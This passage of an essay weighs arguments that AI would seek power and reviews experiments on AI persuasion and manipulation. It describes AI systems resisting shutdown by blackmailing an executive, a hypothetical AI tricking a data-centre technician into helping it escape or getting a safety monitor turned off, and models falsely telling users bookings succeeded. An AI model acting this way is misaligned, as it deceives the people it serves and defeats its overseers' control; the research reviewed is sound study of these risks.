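| One quart delivered as soon as possible | On time | Late | None | Never worth it |
| One quart delivered by tonight | 99% likely | 99.9% likely | None | 99.1% |
| As many quarts as possible this year | 10,000 | 500,000 | None | 2% |
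| The same, with a scruple about deceit | 10,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 22% |
| The same, with a stronger scruple | 10,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Never worth it |

The fleet would give the AI the same power in every row. That power is almost worthless to an AI with one quart to deliver, as Thorstad and Gallow would expect, but an AI that always wants more milk delivered would accept a 98% risk of being switched off to get it.

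Scruples don't fully support either side. An AI that minds lying as much as losing ten years of its own honest deliveries will still try the trick if the trick has a one-in-four chance of success. Thorstad's remark about the bank is right for people with strong scruples, and developers would need to give an AI strong scruples too, particularly if they give it an open-ended goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random goals. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that people's ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. The dispute then is whether real models satisfy those premises. The AI with one quart to deliver may not, because it will have finished its work before anyone thinks of overriding it.

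### Counting the bad goals

People in this debate often treat an AI's goals as if they were chosen at random. Far more possible goals are bad for people than good, the argument goes, so a powerful AI will probably have a bad one. In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can hardly learn anything.

Suppose that a network has learned to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and we give it 20 new ones. There are about a million ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. A well-trained network still gets nearly all of the labels right, because training strongly favours some patterns over others. If we merely counted the possibilities, we would wrongly expect the network to fail, because the number of wrong answers has very little to do with how well it performs.

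Thorstad applies the same reasoning to character. He could help an old lady across the road, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her, but thinking of more crimes does not make him more likely to commit one. Gallow uses random desires in his calculations, but only for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to suspect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other thing it might want.

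This objection defeats the simple counting argument, but defenders of step 1 have a better argument. The photographs had correct labels, and training rewarded the network for giving them. But models with quite different aims can earn the same reward. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims for high scores will behave identically whenever helping people gets the highest score, so both will also pass any new test of the same kind. We therefore can't infer which of these two models we have from the network's skill at recognising new photographs.

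Sometimes the reward favours the wrong goal. In Karnofsky's example, a rater is mistaken about five questions in 100, so a model that tells him what he believes scores better than one that tells him the truth. This danger does not depend on counting possible goals.

Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong in such ways but doubts that the errors would be large enough to lead an AI to disempower humanity. One of his examples is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a place full of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Many cases like this involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to leave less room for such mistakes. He argues that no known case comes close to the kind of error that would lead to disempowerment.

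The two sides now disagree about how models behave when pleasing the grader requires something other than doing the job. Later experiments on reward-seeking test this directly.

### Short horizons and limited ambitions

The dangerous AI at the dairy wanted as much milk delivered as possible, without limit, and few customers would ask for that. Grace points out that a player who mainly cares about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to get better at chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have little reason to train an AI to plan that far ahead.

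In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) draws a similar distinction with two trading systems. One has a minute to advise on whether to make a particular trade. The other aims to make as much money as it can, by any means and with no time limit. He considers it an open question whether AI will develop goals of the second kind.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that an intelligent agent would have one overriding goal. It argues that competition among our many values helps us cope with a world we cannot predict, and that an intelligent AI would need to be similarly flexible. This describes people well, but it does not show that an AI with several goals would be safe, since a person with many values can still spend 30 years building a criminal empire.

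Another objection is that developers will probably eliminate fanatical AIs over time. An AI that tries something drastic while it is still weak will probably fail, and its developers will then retrain or delete it. But developers can punish only what they notice, as with the crude lies Karnofsky describes, so an AI that has learned to wait until it is stronger may survive.

Even if all AIs had short horizons, some might still manipulate people. Suppose the AI with one quart of milk to deliver arrives at a gated estate where the guard has orders to admit nobody. It falsely tells him that a diabetic child at number 12 has collapsed and needs the milk, so he opens the gate. The AI has manipulated him even though it has no goal beyond the delivery, such as running the dairy. Step 4 can therefore be true of an AI even if step 2 is false.

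A lie to a guard is far from catastrophic. The stakes would be higher if a coding agent with a deadline falsely told an engineer that a safety monitor was broken and should be turned off. Short-sighted lies could cause a catastrophe only if one were told in a very dangerous setting or a great many added up. Bales notes that many AIs with narrow goals could together leave people with less control than any one of the AIs intended, which is close to gradual disempowerment. The objection makes a patient, secret takeover considerably less likely, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that AIs would manipulate people.

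### Motives that belong to a character

The classic arguments treat an AI as a reasoning machine into which training inserts a goal. Language models may work differently. A model that learns to continue human writing learns how different kinds of people think and talk, and fine-tuning then teaches it to play one character, a helpful assistant. If this account is right, the model's motives are those of whichever character it is playing, and they depend on the context.

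This would be mostly reassuring about step 1. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that training texts express many different human goals and values. Developers can choose a decent character from among them. Thorstad's question about the tumours got the answer a decent person would give. Hardly anyone wants a million more vans, so a character like that would not want them either.

But the same texts are full of swindlers and blackmailers, and include decades of fiction about computers that turn on their makers. If a model meets a scene that resembles one of those stories, such as reading that a new system will replace it and then coming across an engineer's secrets, it may continue as the story usually does. Even if an AI sent the technician at the data centre the false work order because it was playing an escaping AI, the copy would still have escaped.

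Decent characters also manipulate people. A loyal secretary falsely tells callers that the boss is in a meeting, and a fundraiser for a good cause may make donors feel guilty. An assistant character that cares deeply about its user could deceive everyone else on the user's behalf. Developers also keep training the character after choosing it, and long practice at automatically scored tasks might turn a kind assistant into one that cares mostly about its score.

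If an AI's motives depend on the character it is playing and the scene it is in, manipulation should come and go as researchers reword the scenario, whereas a fixed goal should keep producing manipulation for as long as manipulation serves it. A takeover would also be harder to sustain on the character view, since it would probably require many copies of a model to keep playing the same villain for months, through unrelated work. A model could still commit a single harmful deception by playing the villain once.

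### Bargaining and coexistence

Bales asks whether people would lose power even if these objections fail and an AI does want it. He distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* other people. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, which increases her power to do things, but her patients also become able to do more. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so it does not follow that people must lose power when an AI gains it.

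Bales thinks an AI might seek power over people mainly to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". An AI that is too weak cannot control people, while one that is strong enough may not gain much from their work or need to fear their anger. The story of the technician falls within this zone, because a much more capable AI would not need her. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists.

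Even within the zone, force may be a poor choice. Nations often gain more from trade than from war, and an AI that attacked people would face retaliation, perhaps aided by other AIs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI could want power and still care a little about us. States seek power but do not usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to foreigners' welfare.

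Nate Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to us would still be deadly. Plants and animals contain energy that it could use. If it took the sun's energy instead, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people before they built a rival AI. Trade would not protect us for long, in his view, because the AI could eventually make better trading partners out of the same atoms. He compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once people had cars, and which are still around because some people like them.

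In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano objects that Soares should have put numbers on this. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's annual resources is about $100, and we spend far more than that to preserve wild places and on other things that are of no use to us. An AI that cared about us even that much would find us worth sparing. He still thinks an AI takeover would have around a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs might fight each other, or a weaker AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats.

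Soares replies that he was writing only about a completely indifferent AI, and that getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Christiano's argument seems stronger, because it requires only that the AI have a faint preference for keeping people alive. It is hard to be confident that an AI trained on human writing would have no such preference, but an AI that had one could still lie to people constantly.

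Soares's AI is powerful enough to take apart the sun, so it doesn't need to telephone a technician. But indifference also matters much earlier, when an AI is still weak. An AI that gives no weight to the people it deals with has *C* equal to zero in the milk-van formula, and will lie whenever lying improves its chances.

A misaligned AI that openly offered a bargain would reveal its misalignment to its developers, and it could not easily prove that it would keep its side of the deal. Its best bargain may therefore be one that hides its identity and motives from the other side. Bales mentions that AIs might use economic pressure and social manipulation to gain power over people without force. So even if AIs coexisted peacefully with people, they might still deceive them.

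### Which steps the objections weaken

| Objection | Steps | How it weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| Useful AI need not be single-minded | 2 and 4 | It may not plan beyond its task, or look for tricks |
| Slightly wrong values may be harmless | 1 | Its aims may differ from ours without conflicting much |
| Power is not always worth pursuing | 3 and 4 | It may need little from people, and tricking them may not be worth the cost |
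| Counting goals does not predict training | 1 | Most possible goals may be ones that training never produces |
| AI may have short horizons | 2 | It would have no use for a distant payoff |
| Motives follow the character and the scene | 1 and 2 | Bad aims may be rare, and may not last from one task to the next |
| AI might bargain or coexist | 3 and 4 | It may not need people, and honest trade may serve it better if it does |

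The three objections to step 1, alone or together with step 2, overlap a great deal because they all rely on the hope that training on human writing and human feedback produces roughly human aims. Someone who finds all three convincing should not count that hope three times. If they first gave step 1 a probability of 0.8 and halve it because of this hope, they get 0.4. Halving it once for each objection would give 0.1, which is far too low if the objections are either all right or all wrong.

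## Controlled experiments on how far AI can change minds and actions

Doubts about AI's motives don't affect step 5, because a model can be good at manipulating people even if it would never do so unprompted. Step 5 is also the easiest to test, because researchers can tell an ordinary model to change people's minds and then measure how far their opinions move. They have done this with about 113,000 participants in four large studies since 2025. The results are mostly about capability, because the researchers nearly always told the model whom to persuade and of what.

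### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the hardest test so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised version of a paper they first released in June. In four experiments, AI or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with an AI or a human, and the two exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again.

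People's ratings can drift even if nobody tries to persuade them, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much more a group's average rating moves than the control group's. If the control group's average rises from 40 to 41 and another group's rises from 40 to 54, the effect is 13 points.

The researchers tried hard to find humans who might win. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The third group was 19 professional canvassers, whose job is to persuade strangers to support causes and who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

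| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI therefore moved people by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. By the researchers' estimates, the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments fell four points short of AI.

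This is strong evidence about typed conversations between strangers. The researchers point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already trusts. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, so they were willing to sit and read.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI had a large advantage in writing speed. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

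In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching improved their results by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The researchers also made some of the AIs write replies as short and slow as a debater's. The difference between these AIs and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

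So the AI beat the debaters by writing more, and there is no sign that it understood people better than they did. The researchers think the number of checkable factual claims matters most. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was false.

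Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Rational persuasion is supposed to work only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, so making so many claims so quickly might bypass people's reasoning even if every claim were true. But we can't tell from the experiment whether this happened. Each claim may have added a little to a good case, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cared about. Neither would be manipulation, but it would be closer to manipulation if people merely took the length of the list as a sign that the case was strong.

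*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), an earlier and larger study, also suggested that the number of claims matters to persuasion. In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The researchers compared eight instructions, some of which told the model to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were just told to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot, though the information was mostly demographic and political and the conversations were short.

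Making the models more persuasive also tended to make them less truthful. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. But lying did not seem to help, because when they told another model, Llama, to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming any more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of having to produce so many claims. This result does not carry over to the case of the data centre technician, where the AI's success depended on her believing one particular falsehood.

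Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested something close to Barnes's proposal in *Risks from AI persuasion* to train a persuader on people's answers straight after a chat. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method added 2.3 points for openly available models and only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. It made a small model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so companies cannot keep this ability to themselves. The researchers estimate that combining the best model, instructions and training could move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start.

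In a similar study, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a real election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies the team examined. The AIs were more persuasive with people who opposed the candidate than with those who were already supporters.

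Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, disagree with the *Science* study about the importance of facts. They tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using two American issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. In one of their two experiments, they copied the *Science* study's information instruction word for word. On average, it worked no better than a plain request to persuade. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT much less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with the plain request, but by only 11 with the information instruction.

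Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Calls to action, such as urging the person to phone their state representative that week, were most strongly linked to success, while citing sources and numbers had no link to it.

Part of this disagreement is probably about measurement. A reply can contain a dozen checkable claims without naming a source or giving a figure, so it would score high on one team's measure and low on the other's. The link with calls to action may also go the other way, since a model might save them for people who already seem convinced. The best evidence is the experiment with the slowed AI, because the researchers chose at random who would talk to it. It leaves little doubt that quantity matters. But slowing the AI also made it write less and make fewer claims, and participants felt less understood, so nobody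 has yet shown that the claims themselves persuade people.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI with real campaign advertising. On college fees, a conversation with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the conversation usually lasted seven turns, so most of the difference might come from the extra time.

### From opinions to money

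Moving a slider to report an opinion commits a person to nothing, so researchers have also tested whether AI can get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to an AI, and found sizeable effects. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that it also found that effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to make people act.

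The researchers therefore changed the AI's instructions for their fourth experiment, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what an individual donation would achieve. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, which is more than three times the increase. Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

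This is good evidence that AI can affect behaviour as well as stated opinions, but weaker evidence that AI is a better fundraiser than a professional. The canvassers had to type, and the researchers had picked Claude's approach because it had worked in their earlier study. The most anyone could lose was a pound they had just been given. Linch doubts that the result would carry over to ordinary donations.

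### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the experiments on political opinions re-rated their views, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Talking to AI had initially moved people's views by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points, about a seventh, remained in September. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

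The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. When they gave people another £1 after about four and a half months, those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser did not donate detectably more than the control group.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Science* study, and about a third remained in the *Nature* study. If people kept losing 60% of what remained every month, only 1% of the effect would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. In the latest study a seventh remained, so a small part of the change may last. This is a rough comparison between different studies and models, and the true remainder in the latest study could be from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

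Some beliefs may be easier to change for good. Linch mentions a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, an effect that was still present two months later. This may be because people rarely hear anyone argue for their conspiracy theory in the ordinary news, but constantly hear both sides of policy debates.

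Nobody knows how repeated conversations with an AI would change these effects. Every result above comes from one conversation per issue, or a few at most, while someone with an AI companion may talk to it every day. Repeated conversations might keep renewing the effect, or people might get used to the AI's arguments and stop being swayed by them.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

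Most of these studies measured persuasion without separating honest arguments from tricks. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation itself. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Depending on the study, participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them read a set of cards that favoured one option. The others chatted with Gemini, which had secret instructions to push one option. For half of these chats, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative cues.

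The researchers then asked people to act on their decision, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only at the end.

Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers had told it to, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. At the 8.8% rate, more than a third of five-reply chats would contain at least one cue if cues turned up at random. Both percentages come only from the public policy studies, because an AI judge counted the cues and the researchers had checked its judgement only on that subject. Neither measures unprompted manipulation, which other researchers have tested.

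Gemini changed people's minds most in the finance studies, less on public policy and least on health. The researchers also measured two kinds of action for each subject, and Gemini outperformed the cards on only two of the six: signing the petition and investing bonus money. In the health studies, the version with only a covert goal strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training made it dull and repetitive on medical subjects.

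On most measures, the version of Gemini that used over three times as many cues did no better than the other. People were less likely to come round to Gemini's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned outsiders or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting.

This result counts slightly against step 4. If Gemini did about as well without the extra manipulation, an AI has less reason to manipulate people, which fits Binder's view that honest persuasion is usually the easiest kind. But the eight cues are fairly crude tactics. The study did not test an elaborate lie like the false work order, and there may be no honest way to get a technician to help an AI escape.

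The results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Nearly all the other evidence comes from Western countries, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

### The covert trial on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a much less ethical test on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They had AI accounts join the discussions without telling the forum's users or asking for their consent to an experiment. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

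Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's real users for changing minds. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid contractors to rate its arguments on the same kind of topic. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

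These lies are a serious ethical fault, because people may have confided in a victim or a counsellor who did not exist. Linch condemns the study but argues that its faults make it more realistic, since an AI trying to take over would not follow research ethics either. This is a fair point about the lying, but the forum was an unusually easy place to persuade people, because everyone there had asked for counterarguments. Most human users are also amateurs writing quick comments, so beating 98% of them does not put an AI above professionals. We also can't tell how much the false identities helped. The trial is a useful warning that a model will lie about who it is in a real setting and that people may not notice, but it is poor evidence of how persuasive AI is.

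### Getting people to listen

In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people for their attention. Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is the hardest part of persuasion, and that these experiments skip it. He accepts that AI is persuasive once a conversation has begun, but thinks the difficulty of getting people to listen, and then of shifting views they already hold, will limit its influence for the foreseeable future.

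A test by researchers at Yale supports him. They placed an advertisement on Facebook offering people a dollar to talk to an AI about politics. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, 8,000 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them had a conversation of at least two turns. If the AI moved each of those 73 by 12.9 points, as in the laboratory, the average opinion among all 8,000 would shift by 0.12 points, and only 0.02 points would remain after several months.

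Political campaigns have run into the same problem. Tadepalli describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those kept going for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters targeted. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful to a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

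Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on elections. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect votes and because it concerns advertisements rather than conversations. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is somewhat better. In its first report on covert influence operations that used its models, OpenAI described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

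People may also refuse to talk to a political AI on principle. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the United States and Britain, asked people to judge such contact before experiencing any. It argues that AI persuasion can have little reach if people consider the contact itself illegitimate.

All this is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon change the minds of whole populations by sending them messages. It is less reassuring about an AI that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a trusted adviser already has their attention. A low response rate also doesn't protect us from an AI that is looking for a helper. Seventy-three replies from 8,000 people would be far too few for a political campaign, but an AI that needs someone to collect a parcel needs only one person.

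### Labels and other defences

There is little sign so far that telling people they are dealing with an AI protects them from being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people familiar with how AI models work are harder for the models to persuade, perhaps because they expect mistakes. But outside an experiment, people may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade them. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and learns that the dish is a politician's favourite.

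Requiring AI to tell the truth would protect people from false beliefs, but it might not make them harder to sway. As the philosopher Adina Roskies told Scientific American, "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy." If true and false claims are equally persuasive, an AI that makes only true claims could still push people towards its chosen side by leaving out facts that support the other.

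The defence with the best experimental support is to slow the AI down. Forcing it to write short replies at human speed cut its effect from about 14 points to about 10. Companies could impose such a limit, at least for conversations about politics, but most customers want quick and thorough answers. None of these measures would have saved the technician at the data centre. She thought she was talking to her supervisor, and an AI pretending to be him would not have labelled itself. A rule that staff must ring supervisors only on numbers from the company directory would have protected her better.

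### Does any of this amount to superhuman manipulation?

In October 2026, Linch rated AI below the average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, a surprisingly low rating for a model that beats champion debaters. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world than to the experiments, which Linch considers contrived. But Linch also warns that the experiments may understate what AI can do, because they often use older models and researchers may not draw out the models' best performance.

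Linch and Simon both accept the laboratory results and think AI has much less influence outside the laboratory. They disagree about how long this will last. Simon expects attention and stubbornness to remain obstacles, while Linch fears AI will become good at the skills laboratory experiments don't measure.

The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters suggests that present models' advantage is superhuman typing speed rather than superhuman insight into people. Speed helps in a chat window, but it would help much less on the telephone, where an AI cannot talk much faster than a person without sounding odd. The tie may therefore be a better guide to the technician's phone call than the AI's lead over the same debaters at full speed. Nobody has run a comparable test with voices, though, and a cloned voice brings advantages of its own.

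Averages also don't show how far the most persuadable people move. Those people matter most to the argument, because an AI that can approach many people needs to persuade only them. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that one person in six moved 78 points and the rest did not move. The actual pattern is somewhere in between, and some people do move a very long way. 虎嗅网 mentions a British woman who began by completely rejecting harsher penalties for peaceful protesters, at 0 out of 100, and reached 84.7 after arguing with Claude.

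Even so, changing someone's opinion of protesters is very different from getting them to do something dangerous. Participants in these experiments risked nothing by agreeing, and donors could lose at most £1. Someone who opens a firewall or mixes unknown chemicals could lose their job or go to prison. They have usually been trained not to do it, and colleagues may stop them. Experiments with such small stakes become less informative as the personal risk of an act increases.

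In some ways, though, tricking someone is easier than changing their mind. The technician only had to believe one false thing about a work order for as long as it took to follow it, without adopting a new political view or coming to like AI. The trick would work even if the effect wore off by the following week, so the steep decline from 12.9 points to 1.9 offers no protection against it. That decline offers more protection against plans that depend on lasting loyalty, such as recruiting allies.

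Ethics rules prevent researchers from settling the matter with a more realistic experiment. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing people real harm in a study would be indefensible, so they invented the supplements and explained everything afterwards. A research review committee at Google DeepMind supervised the work. No such committee would let an AI try to trick a real technician into opening a real firewall, because that would endanger customers who hadn't agreed to take part.

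A mock data centre staffed by volunteers would be safe, but the volunteers would know that nothing terrible could happen, much like the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box games. The closest thing to a realistic test is probably the fake scam email that many employers send to their staff. The employees don't know it is a test, and clicking the link does no damage.

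## Laboratory tests of whether models choose to manipulate

A model that can out-argue a champion debater might never mislead anyone unless told to. To find out, researchers give a model a job and an opportunity to deceive or pressure someone, then count how often it does so. The people in the tests are fictional, so nobody gets hurt, and researchers can run the same scene hundreds of times. Google DeepMind's figure of 8.8% does not show whether a model would mislead people without being told to, because Gemini had a covert goal.

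### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" study of June 2025. The researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. Nobody told it to act on either fact. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that its own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

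Models also lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal corporate secrets, according to Fortune (2025). The researchers saw this behavior in models from different companies, which they thought pointed to "a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models".

The obvious objection is that the scenario left the models with little else to do. Anthropic stressed this itself, explaining that it had limited the models' choices to force certain behaviour and that leading models normally refuse harmful requests. In the milk-van formula, *N* is almost zero because a model that does nothing will achieve nothing, so it should blackmail the executive unless it has a scruple, *C*, strong enough to stop it. The test therefore measures how models behave when a scruple is the only thing in the way, and most of the time the scruple was too weak. It doesn't measure how often a real agent would face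 such a situation, so the 96% figure is not the chance that Claude will blackmail its user.

The scenario also resembles a thriller, so the models may have just been continuing the story. Because blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, the study is better evidence that models would harm someone to reach a goal than that they would trick an unsuspecting technician.

A low blackmail rate from a newer model would be hard to interpret. Newspapers around the world described the scenario, so newer models' training data probably includes accounts of it, and the models may have learned to behave well only in that scenario. Tests with unfamiliar scenarios are more informative about newer models.

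### Persuasion that nobody asked for

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot tries to persuade people without being asked, which is a much milder behavior. It used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for plainly harmful acts. For each claim, a simulated user wrote that they did not believe it. An AI judge decided whether the model's first reply tried to persuade the user that the claim was true.

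The researchers first tried to change the model's character by steering. This method adds a pattern of numbers corresponding to a trait, such as malice or flattery, to the model's internal activity while it runs, and leaves its weights unchanged. The steered models displayed the trait, but they did not consistently attempt more persuasion, and none argued for a plainly harmful claim.

Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on malicious answers and another on honest arguments about harmless subjects.

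| Type of claim | Original model | After malicious answers | After honest arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |

The model trained on malicious answers became malicious, which is not very surprising. The results in the last column are more worrying, because the researchers had removed every deliberately deceptive argument from that training data and the model still became more than twice as likely to argue for conspiracy theories. When one simulated user condemned kidnapping and torture, the model replied that "there may be situations where such extreme measures are necessary". A company that fine-tunes a model to sell shoes could cause a similar side effect without noticing.

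These results all come from one small model, and nobody checked the AI judge's decisions against human ones. Chang and colleagues also counted all attempts at persuasion, including those that failed or weren't manipulative. A model that argues openly for a conspiracy theory is a problem, but it may not be deceiving anyone about what it is doing.

### Training on users' approval

An earlier experiment showed that a model can learn to manipulate people without being given examples. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users liked, and repeated the process.

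In one setting, the model was supposed to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to people who wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and it learned to give it. These habits appeared after only a few rounds of training.

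Most real people would not reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so the researchers made most of the simulated users sensible. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background information. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice.

Ordinary checks could easily miss this manipulation. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests). Adding safety training or using another AI to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it backfired and the manipulation became subtler.

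The main weakness is that all the users were AIs. The researchers also planted the hints by having another model write backgrounds that implied a user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people are harder to read and often leave no rating. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger would exist even if only a small minority of real users behaved like the simulated ones, which seems plausible.

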